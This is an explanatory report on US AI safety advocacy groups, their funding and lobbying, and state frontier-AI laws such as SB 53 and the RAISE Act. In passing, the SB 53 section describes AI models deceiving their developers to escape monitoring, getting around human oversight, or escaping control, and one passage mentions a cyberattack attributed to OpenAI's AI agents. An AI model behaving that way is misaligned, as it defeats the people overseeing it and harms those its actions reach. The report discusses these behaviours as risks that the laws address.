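A government relations professional who replied to Green-Lowe's appeal offered a different explanation. This person wrote that opponents had campaigned effectively to tie AI safety groups to their wealthy funders, with coverage in outlets such as Politico, and had made it riskier for a prominent donor to support federal policy work. Green-Lowe believed that CAIP had helped turn press coverage from suspicion to support. Both may be true, since a donor can remember a hostile article long after coverage has improved. No funder is on record as refusing CAIP for this reason.

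Other readers suspected a conflict of interest, because some major donors own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. Little evidence supports that suspicion in CAIP's case. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet the fund that distributes his money was one of CAIP's main supporters.

The best-supported explanation is that funders had doubts about CAIP and few donors would support any group of its kind. A general refusal to fund advocacy can't fully explain the closure, because the CAIS Action Fund's revenue grew fivefold in 2024 and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation. But those groups presented themselves in more familiar political terms, while CAIP was unusually blunt about catastrophe. Only a handful of institutions would fund a 501(c)(4), far fewer than fund ordinary charities, so a lukewarm reputation among them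 was enough to close CAIP.

### How much money went to advocacy?

Williams also estimated how much AI safety spending went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of work a 501(c)(4) does. He looked through major funders' published grants and judged, without a full calculation, that less than 2 percent went to it. He then raised his estimate to 1 to 15 percent, with 90 percent confidence, to allow for unpublished gifts. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 1 to 10 percent, with a best guess of 2.5 percent, which Williams used.

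He estimated total spending on AI safety at between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million. If advocacy received 2.5 percent of that $800 million, it would have received about $20 million a year.

| Assumption | Total AI safety spending | Advocacy's share | Money for advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $400 million | 1% | $4 million |
| Best guess | $800 million | 2.5% | $20 million |
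| Highest | $2 billion | 15% | $300 million |

The highest result is 75 times the lowest, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of scale. The bottom of the range is almost certainly too low, because CAIP's $1.6 million budget and the $2.4 million the CAIS Action Fund spent in 2024 add up to $4 million before counting any other group.

The definition also leaves out much of what people usually call advocacy, and would exclude most of the AI Policy Institute's polls and the Future of Life Institute's open letters. Williams had worked for CAIP and was asking readers to donate to similar groups, although he was open about the weaknesses of his method. The estimate describes 2025 and is now out of date because of the election money of 2026.

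The better evidence that advocacy was underfunded is that a group with regular access to congressional offices could not raise $1.6 million in a field that spent hundreds of millions. Even an accurate figure for advocacy's share of funding would not show this, because technical research needs expensive computing and specialists who could earn far more at AI companies, while a lobbying group can operate on a couple of million dollars.

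### Other closures, spin-offs and changes of name

CAIP is the only US advocacy group founded in 2023 or early 2024 that is known to have closed by December 2026. No groups in the field are known to have merged, but they have cooperated by writing joint letters and co-sponsoring bills. Most of the other entries in the table are spin-offs or name changes, and two of the organizations listed are not advocacy groups.

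| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Center for AI Safety created the CAIS Action Fund | To lobby beyond a charity's limits |
| Early 2024 | Daniel Colson's AI Policy Network began lobbying alongside his AI Policy Institute | To ask Congress for particular bills |
| April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center, closed | Its faculty had frozen hiring and fundraising, then declined to renew staff contracts |
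| By the end of 2024 | Encode Justice became Encode | No clear public reason; its work had spread well beyond algorithmic bias |
| By early 2025 | Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues started the Secure AI Project | To specialize in state law |
| Mid-2025 | The Center for AI Policy closed | Lack of money |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving | To reflect its work with more donors |

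The Future of Humanity Institute is included here because the Centre for the Governance of AI began there. The institute's closure removed an academic base for research on existential risk but did not reduce lobbying.

Williams hoped someone would start a "CAIP 2.0", and he put together a package of internal documents to help them. He regretted that, as far as he knew, no advocacy group was still working on a detailed law that could substantially reduce the risk. ARI's framework and Trahan's bill have since filled part of that gap. No successor has publicly taken over CAIP's name or its model bill.

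## Americans for Responsible Innovation: the large Washington generalist

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was hiring while the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was running out of money. By 2025 it had a reputation as the biggest advocacy team in the field. In October 2026 its staff page, *Team*, listed 38 people, almost four times as many as CAIP ever employed. ARI is a generalist that works on the harms AI already causes as well as on catastrophic risk. It has its own policy researchers and also hires lobbying firms.

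### Founders and niche

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, who had run a digital health company, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. The group says in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* that it covers "current harms, national security concerns, and emerging risks" and works with both parties.

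ARI has lobbied on a wide range of bills, from the yearly spending bills that fund NIST to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. In July 2026 it released a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,200 registered voters, 71 percent of whom wanted stricter rules or limits on building data centers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*. That month it also helped lead a joint letter asking President Trump to investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents.

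Because ARI works on many AI issues, it has something to offer almost any congressional office. A member who has never thought about losing control of AI may already worry about fake images of teenagers or a data center in the district, and ARI can start there. Its similarly varied advisers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrolled AI; the labor economist Erik Brynjolfsson; and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. But a group with many causes also has more to lose in a compromise. If a law traded consumer protections for strict rules on frontier AI, ARI would have to abandon one of its stated priorities to accept it, while the CAIS Action Fund would not.

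Legis1 places ARI in a "middle lane" between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of existential risk. The label fits ARI's name and early tone better than it fits the blunt joint letter to Senate leaders that ARI published in September 2026.

### Funders and finances

ARI, a 501(c)(4), refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States, and says its donors have no say in how it operates. It names three organizations as supporters, Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action, and a few individuals, including both founders and their wives.

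ARI's largest known early grant was more than $2.9 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2024, according to the grants database Impala. That was about 55 percent of ARI's revenue that year. Impala's summary also lists $16.8 million from the fund, more than three times ARI's 2024 revenue, but this is probably an error, since Impala records only one grant.

Gastfriend and Carson also run a charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, founded in 2024. The figures below come from the two organizations' tax returns, as republished by Siviq.

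| | ARI, 2023 | ARI, 2024 | Center for Responsible Innovation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $501,673 | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
| Spending | $23,064 | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Of which pay and benefits | $0 | $1,353,285 | $0 |
| Employees | None paid | 8 | 0 |
| Net assets at year end | $478,609 | $3,130,427 | $3,676,715 |

ARI's revenue grew tenfold in 2024, but $3.1 million of it was pledges that donors had not yet paid. Without those pledges, ARI took in about $2.1 million and spent $2.6 million. It ended the year with roughly $265,000 in cash, enough for a little over five weeks at that year's average rate of spending. CAIP had about the same cushion when it appealed for donations in May 2025, but ARI could also count on the $3.1 million in pledges.

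The charity was more comfortable financially, with nearly $2.6 million in cash and no staff to pay. A few large donors supplied most of its revenue. Almost all its spending was a $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, which holds policy seminars and conferences. On the return Siviq shows, the charity told the IRS that it had attended the events to check that the money served charitable purposes. Carson, Gastfriend and Adam Pastrich, the chief of staff, held the same posts at both organizations, and ARI owed the charity $110,283 at the end of the year. Yet both organizations, like the CAIS Action Fund, answered "no" when the IRS asked whether they were related to another entity.

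Together, the two spent about $3.5 million in 2024 and raised almost $9.9 million, well over twice as much as the CAIS Action Fund.

ARI says that Founders Pledge, a donor adviser, recommends donating to it. Founders Pledge excluded 501(c)(4)s in the spring of 2025, so this is a change unless the recommendation applies only to ARI's charity.

### Staff and hired lobbyists

ARI had 8 employees in 2024. Less than two years after 2024 ended, its staff page listed 38 people, including one non-resident fellow. Pay and benefits averaged about $169,000 per employee in 2024. At that rate, a staff of 37 would cost more than $6 million a year, over twice ARI's total spending in 2024. This estimate is rough because the first employees were mostly senior and some worked only part of the year.

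Judging by their titles, 18 of the 38 work on policy research and design, five on relations with Congress and the executive branch, four on communications, and one on managing coalitions. So ARI has more than three policy specialists for every in-house lobbyist, which is unusual for an organization whose legal form exists largely to permit lobbying. The specialists can draft legislative text and answer a committee's technical questions, both of which CAIP tried to do with a staff of ten.

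Doug Calidas, a lobbyist who leads government affairs, was the highest-paid employee in 2024. He earned $463,054 including benefits, compared with $260,860 for Gastfriend. Carson worked about ten hours a week without pay.

Outside firms do much of the remaining lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* names Lisa Kountoupes, a former White House liaison to the House, and Patrick Hayes, once chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin. On January 9, 2026, ARI hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, whose two lobbyists had never before registered at the federal level or worked in Congress. Legis1 interpreted the hire as a bet on technical expertise over connections, which may be right, though the firm's registration form describes its business only as consulting and government affairs.

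### Checking the $2.81 million

Legis1 reports that ARI spent $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026. It doesn't say whether this total includes reports from the firms ARI hired as well as ARI's own quarterly reports, which would count the firms' fees twice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) disclosed $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July through September 2024 and named two lobbyists, Calidas and Satya Thallam. The amount is plausible because three months of the two men's pay, plus a quarter of that year's fees to lobbying firms, comes to about $333,000, and neither man would have spent all his time on activities that the law counts as lobbying.

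If ARI had kept spending $230,000 a quarter, it would have reported about $1.6 million through December 2025 or $1.8 million through March 2026. Legis1's figure is $2.81 million, about $1 million more. Legis1 also lists totals for three outside firms, which add up to $980,000. Subtracting them leaves $1.83 million, close to the $1.84 million that ARI would have spent over eight quarters at $230,000.

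The match suggests, but does not prove, that Legis1 counted the firms' fees twice. ARI was hiring quickly, and its own lobbying could easily have risen to $350,000 or $400,000 a quarter, which would make $2.81 million correct. ARI's federal lobbying over the period probably cost between $1.8 million and $2.8 million. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* gives an undated total of $2.1 million, which falls within that range.

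The figures for individual firms don't match perfectly either.

| Outside firm | ARI's tax return, 2024 only | Legis1's totals to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | $227,500 | $600,000 |
| Navigators Global | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| Mindset Advocacy | Not listed | $240,000 |

Navigators apparently received $100,000 more in one year than it disclosed over the whole period. The most likely explanation is that some of its work, such as strategic advice, did not count as federal lobbying, although Legis1 may also have missed a report. ARI also paid $118,000 in 2024 to the law firm DLA Piper, listed on ARI's tax return as an advocacy and policy consultant.

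### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

ARI's best-known victory came in the summer of 2025, when it and many other groups helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws.

In May, House Republicans added a moratorium to H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It set no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

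Opponents could not use a filibuster in the Senate, because budget bills need only a simple majority there. But every provision of such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. States could get a share of a new $500 million fund only if they did not enforce their AI laws.

ARI helped organize a June 3 letter to Congress in which 260 state lawmakers opposed the moratorium. The signatories came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Longterm Wiki. They made up under 4 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, but the even party split mattered more than their number. The moratorium was a Republican proposal in a bill that Democrats already opposed, so only Republicans could remove it, and the letter showed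 them that Republican state lawmakers wanted to keep the power to regulate AI.

Many better-known opponents made the same case. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in late June. Child-safety groups, labor unions, musicians and populist conservatives also objected, each with different laws to protect. For example, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did not want Congress to suspend her state's ban on AI imitations of singers' voices without permission.

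Blackburn was the central figure. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not put an undue burden on AI. Her allies objected that this condition could cancel the exceptions, and she withdrew from the deal the next day. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

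More senators supported the moratorium than the lopsided vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. The result had been in doubt two days earlier.

It is hard to say how much ARI contributed to the moratorium's defeat. It reported lobbying on H.R. 1, and few other AI safety groups could have organized a letter on that scale. But the governors and attorneys general had more influence over Republican senators, and Blackburn changed her mind in large part out of concern for children and musicians. ARI probably helped make opposition respectable among Republicans, but there is no good evidence that the moratorium would have survived without it.

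ARI also left the fight with an alliance it could use again. Later that year, supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Trump then issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. By Legis1's count, 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were circulating a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Lawmakers publish such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. *The Flood*, Anton Leicht's essay on political money and AI safety, describes the nearly 300-page draft as a bargain. Congress would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed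 AI Safety Institute at NIST. In return, AI companies would get federal preemption of many state laws on AI development, which they had long wanted.

ARI opposed the draft. With the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, it organized a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the preemption provision, The Hill reported on June 16. ARI had used the same method in 2025 against the moratorium, which, unlike the draft, contained no safety rules.

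ARI also ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads focused on preemption, linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and did not mention the draft's safety provisions. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children and an appeal to oppose preemption.

Leicht doesn't explain why ARI singled out Trahan. Her support mattered more than Obernolte's in one respect, because he already favored preemption and having a Democrat as co-author made it look bipartisan. Democrats are also more exposed to criticism from unions and child-safety groups.

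### Leicht's criticism

Leicht admits that he liked the draft and wanted safety advocates to take it more seriously. He doesn't call ARI's strategy unreasonable. He thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway, and he objects mainly to how it failed.

Leicht wants new bargains to come from members of Congress who care about frontier AI, disagree with most advocates about copyright, privacy or jobs, and would trade some state laws for strong federal safety rules. He argues that, after watching what happened to Trahan, these members may expect a scolding and an attack ad if they propose one. He also suggests that some potential co-sponsors may have rejected the draft simply because they trusted the safety groups, though he doesn't claim to know of any.

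He traces the problem to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Its members include committed Democrats, the populist right, unions, and child-safety groups. They agree that states should be able to regulate AI but on little else, and most would never give up state laws in exchange for rules that address only catastrophic risk. This makes the alliance much better at blocking bills than at negotiating them.

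Leicht also thinks there are too few organizations to try other approaches. He expects employees of AI companies to have a lot of money to donate once their employers go public, and fears that it will all go to a handful of groups committed to the same tactics. He mentions ARI's connection to Public First, the election network that Carson leads with Chris Stewart. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes the network's super PACs. Leicht wants donors to fund more groups with different views, rather than ARI to change its views.

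He is right about the ads, if he describes them accurately. A voter who saw only the ads would have thought that Trahan wanted to free AI companies from regulation, when her draft would have put new federal duties on the most powerful ones. That fits poorly with ARI's stated mission of helping policymakers develop a "thoughtful governance framework." The violent imagery is also hard to justify without knowing which state laws the draft would have overridden. If it overrode only laws on how companies develop models, states could still have regulated many of the ways people use them, and the connection to a school shooting would be remote. The ads would be easier to defend if the draft also overrode laws on dangerous chatbots.

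Leicht's prediction about frightened politicians is harder to assess, because he worries about those who never propose anything, and nobody can count them. Trahan was not deterred, since her office published the summary of her bill on independent auditors for very large developers in July, but she had already committed herself to the issue.

### The case for waiting

According to Leicht, ARI and its allies believe that Congress will have to offer better terms later, because public concern about AI is growing and states keep passing laws. On this view, advocates should defeat weak deals in the meantime.

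The recent record supports them. In 2025 Congress considered suspending state AI laws for ten years with nothing in return. A year later, a Republican who favored preemption was co-writing a bill that would have made the strongest state safety rules national. If advocates had settled for the five-year compromise in June 2025, they would have lost most of their bargaining power.

Waiting is also less risky when state laws stay in force. If the Obernolte–Trahan draft failed, California's SB 53 and the other state laws still applied, whereas the failure of CAIP's model bill left the country with no binding rules of the kind CAIP wanted. Preemption would also be hard to undo. Green-Lowe's reason for working in Congress was that its acts tend to last, which is also a reason to be careful about what it enacts. If a federal law barred states from acting and later proved too weak, advocates would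 have to persuade Congress to reopen it over the companies' opposition.

The argument for accepting a deal depends mostly on how soon advanced AI becomes dangerous. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two or three years would see little value in an excellent law in 2030. States also can't do everything the draft proposed, such as funding a federal testing center, and they have less power than Washington over companies based elsewhere. The next offer may not be better, either. A future Congress could add preemption to a bill it has to pass, as supporters tried to do twice in 2025, or the courts could strike down some of the state laws that give advocates their leverage.

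Opposing the draft still looks reasonable. Leicht himself gave it little chance of becoming law, so ARI gave up little by opposing it, and accepting preemption in principle would have weakened its position in the next negotiation. But ARI could have opposed the draft while acknowledging its safety provisions and saying which ones it wanted to keep. The ads wasted that opportunity, and ARI could have waited without running them.

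### The August framework and the state campaign

On August 10, 2026, the Washington Post reported that ARI was releasing its own framework for governing frontier AI. The group could now point to that plan when critics accused it of merely obstructing other people's proposals.

On preemption, ARI and the other signatories of the September letter wanted a floor, a federal standard that states may exceed. The companies wanted a ceiling, which states may not exceed, because their main complaint about state laws is having to follow different rules in different places. A floor would not solve that problem, so they would have much less reason to support a federal law. ARI can either find enough votes to pass a floor over their objections or eventually accept some limits on the states. Those limits might, for example, cover only rules for frontier developers and leave state laws on children, fraud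 and employment alone.

Meanwhile, ARI is pushing for more state laws. On September 10 it announced a new branch to work on AI policy in all 50 states, covering frontier risks and threats to workers and families. Carson said the states "can no longer be treated as a secondary front," according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). ARI planned to hire staff for the branch, though a month later no job title on its staff page mentioned the states.

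The new branch fits the strategy of waiting, since each additional state law gives the companies another reason to want a federal one. It also takes ARI into helping to write state laws, which smaller groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project had been doing for years. ARI had previously defended the states' right to regulate AI mostly from Washington.

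## Encode and the Secure AI Project: work on state laws

By the time Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) announced its state branch in September 2026, Encode had worked on frontier AI laws in three states. The Secure AI Project, a newer and more specialized group, co-sponsored the first of these laws, California's SB 53. Both groups drew on experience from the failed campaign for SB 1047.

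### From algorithmic bias to catastrophic risk

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in July 2020, as a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose. California was about to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a system that used algorithms to assess defendants. Revanur had read about racial bias in court software and volunteered for the campaign against the measure. According to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, she noticed how few young people took part. Voters rejected the proposition that November. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*, published the next year, she said her generation had risen up over climate change and guns but not yet over technology.

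The network spread through schools and colleges. The Williams Record, the student newspaper at her first college, reported that it included 600 students from 40 countries. By June 2024, Encode Justice claimed more than 50 chapters, said its workshops had reached over 20,000 students, and claimed some credit for local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. But the chapters were autonomous, so the number of chapters is a poor guide to how many people the national organization could mobilize for a particular bill.

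Revanur explained her change of priorities in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in effective altruism. In 2020 she feared that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to AI systems that were not good enough to make them. Friends tried and failed to interest her in catastrophic risk. ChatGPT appeared during her first year at college, and using language models every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated the technology. She now worries more that society is unprepared for how capable AI will become.

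Encode's program broadened over the next two years. In October 2023 it joined the Future of Life Institute in calling for AI licensing, and in 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047. It also kept working on existing AI harms, including deepfake pornography. By the end of 2024 it had dropped "Justice" from its name, though a California Assembly committee was still using the old name in September 2025.

Encode also stopped relying on students. Revanur said volunteers could produce a burst of calls to a member of Congress, but that these campaigns took too much effort to organize and rarely led to the political results Encode wanted. She also doubted that Encode could honestly claim to speak for the public, because people's views on AI vary and are often vague.

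Encode now recruits organizations that already have a position on some part of AI policy and lets them speak for themselves. Its allies include parents whose children died after using AI companions, musicians and actors who want to stop AI from copying their voices, and conservative family groups. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) never found a good answer when congressional offices asked whom it represented, and these allies help Encode with that problem.

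But Encode can't direct these allies as it could direct members, and most of them care about something other than catastrophic risk. Revanur acknowledged that uniting them against a common enemy is much easier than uniting them behind a proposal. To avoid drifting towards whatever its partners want, Encode sets internal limits on what it will support. For example, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks partners' child-safety bills for their effect on free speech.

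### Encode's staff, budget and funders

In August 2026 Encode listed ten people on its website, as many as CAIP had at its peak. Seven worked in Washington and one each in Sacramento, San Francisco and Boston. Revanur is president, and Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors. Calvin and Brian McGrail, now Encode's senior policy counsel, both came from the CAIS Action Fund.

Encode is known for its work on state laws but keeps most of its staff in Washington, because Congress could override those laws. Billen runs monthly calls that coordinate hundreds of allies against federal preemption. Encode says on its website that it "built and still run[s]" that coalition. Revanur made a more modest claim in her interview, saying that Encode had contributed to it alongside groups such as ARI. Encode also claims credit for a provision in the defense act for 2025 that requires a positive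 action by the president before any launch of a nuclear weapon.

Encode does not give its budget on its website. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year for a team of the same size, so Encode probably needs a similar amount.

Encode's federal lobbying is small. Encode (2025) reported $50,000 for April through June 2025, about a fifth of what ARI had disclosed for one quarter of 2024. The $50,000 excludes any work in Sacramento or Albany. Gandhi and Billen lobbied on the moratorium in H.R. 1, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the yearly defense bill. That September, Encode also hired an outside firm, TheGroup DC. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings, but these appear to include only the firm's reports and not Encode's own.

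Encode's donors changed along with its aims. As of 2023, InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* named the Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations. America's Promise and We Are Family were still on Encode's donor list in 2026, together with the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation and a fund for young people working on responsible technology. The list also included two of the main funders of AI safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode therefore depends less on AI safety donors than CAIP did.

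Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies. The rule does not cover early investors in those companies, such as Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, though there is no sign that this affected Encode's work.

### The Secure AI Project

Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside had founded the Secure AI Project by early 2025. Beckstead, its chief executive, has a doctorate in philosophy and was an early employee of Open Philanthropy, where he made grants for AI safety research. He later ran the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of FTX, until the exchange collapsed, and then led policy work at the Center for AI Safety. He therefore has inside knowledge of the field's funders, but his past at FTX could be as awkward for a lobbying campaign as the Center's FTX grant.

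Woodside had worked on SB 1047 as a policy analyst at the CAIS Action Fund. He and Encode's Gandhi discussed that campaign on Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast*, including how they had amended the bill in response to criticism. Staff from Encode and the Secure AI Project had therefore already worked together when the two groups co-sponsored SB 53 in 2025 with Economic Security California Action.

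The Secure AI Project specializes in drafting and sponsoring state bills, with a focus on severe harm from advanced AI. Its staff numbers, budget and donors are much less well documented than Encode's. California suits this work because outside organizations can formally sponsor bills there. Official analyses list a bill's sponsors, so they show that the Secure AI Project had a recognized role in SB 53, but not which clauses it wrote.

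### SB 53: what the sponsors gave up

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener began cautiously with a new bill. Its first version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, and in July Wiener amended his bill to add requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In a press release from Encode, Woodside presented the bill as a way to carry out the report's recommendations. This made the bill harder for Newsom to reject, since he had commissioned the report. Encode also told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final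 amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

Those amendments weakened the bill considerably. The table follows *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a September 11 hearing, and its analysis of the bill's July version.

| Provision | Earlier drafts in 2025 | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
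| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | The attorney general could make them | A state department advises the legislature |
| Risk assessments of models for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
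| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Overridden by the state |

The last change is ironic, since Encode was fighting at the same time to stop Congress from overriding state laws.

Revanur most regretted losing the audits and was proudest of keeping internal deployment in the bill, meaning a company's use of a model before or without releasing it. She said industry lobbyists wanted this part removed and Encode's negotiators saved it. It matters because a company may run its most capable system internally for months without the public knowing. The sponsors won only part of what they wanted. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public cannot see them.

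### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. In the framework, the developer has to explain, among other things:

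- how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous
- what safeguards it then applies
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight

The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

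Each company decides what goes in its safety plan, so a weak plan can be legal. But the company must follow its plan, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Before SB 53, a company that broke a voluntary safety promise risked mainly bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

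Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Late amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. If thieves copied a model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone was injured or killed, or another part of the definition applied. By then the state would have lost its best chance to prevent the harm. One part of the definition, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

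Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks can report concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Revanur described the law as giving lab employees a secure way to warn the state about internal deployments. In the September text, employees' warnings go to the attorney general, while a separate confidential channel at the Office of Emergency Services is for the developers' own risk summaries.

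SB 53 relies on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required specific safety controls, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted. Anthropic and the Service Employees International Union supported SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet wanted more changes.

### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

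Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

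Encode says it "helped pass" the RAISE Act, a weaker claim than formally sponsoring legislation, as it did in California. Revanur said outside groups rarely get as close to the drafting in other states as they do in California. In her interview, she credited Bores and Gounardes with leading the effort in New York. Outsiders can't easily tell what Encode changed in the bill's text, and the Secure AI Project's role is even harder to document.

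Encode kept working after the governor signed the bill. Revanur said the group was trying to make sure the enforcement offices in both states had experts and enough money. She admitted that states often lack the federal government's specialists and information security, even though AI companies will send them sensitive material. If a law lets companies decide what goes in their safety plans, an underfunded office that can't recognize a poor plan will add little to it.

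### Illinois adds audits

In the last week of May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by August. The sponsors of SB 53 had traded away the same requirement in California. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, although it had opposed mandatory audits the year before.

Encode says it also helped pass this law and that its representatives appeared beside Pritzker at the signing ceremony. Their presence suggests that his office considered the group an ally, but it doesn't show that Encode wrote the audit requirement or won votes for it. The evidence for Encode's role in Illinois is its own account.

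Revanur thought OpenAI had changed its mind partly because its researchers had put pressure on its lobbyists once they learned more about the company's political activities. She also credited outside critics who had stayed willing to negotiate, and thought some people at OpenAI had realized that fighting every bill was making the public angrier. She did not claim that Encode had changed the company's mind. Encode wanted to remain on speaking terms with OpenAI, even after the company subpoenaed Calvin in 2025, because it expected to meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state capital.

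### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

Encode pushes for modest state laws because it expects each one to raise the minimum standard and make the next easier to pass. Revanur usually picks a practice that a few AI companies already follow voluntarily and tries to make it compulsory for all of them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she argued that once one governor has signed such a law and received credit for it, politicians in other states feel safer going further.

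She believes even defeats can help. The SB 1047 campaign recruited unions and actors, made frontier AI a familiar subject in Sacramento, and led Newsom to appoint the experts whose report became the basis of SB 53. But she thinks SB 1047 may have required too much too soon, and that the mere mention of liability turned people against it. Encode now prefers to save stronger demands for when the risks are higher and politicians are more receptive.

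The sequence of laws fits her theory. California required disclosure, New York added faster reporting and a dedicated office, and Illinois added audits. But some of this progress did not depend on SB 53. New York's legislature had passed its stronger bill three months before Newsom signed California's. Bores said in *Frontier Model Safety*, a 2025 talk about state bills, that Illinois had already come "really close" to passing a transparency law. AI systems also improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, and Revanur agreed that new reasoning models had made people in Sacramento more anxious before SB 53 passed.

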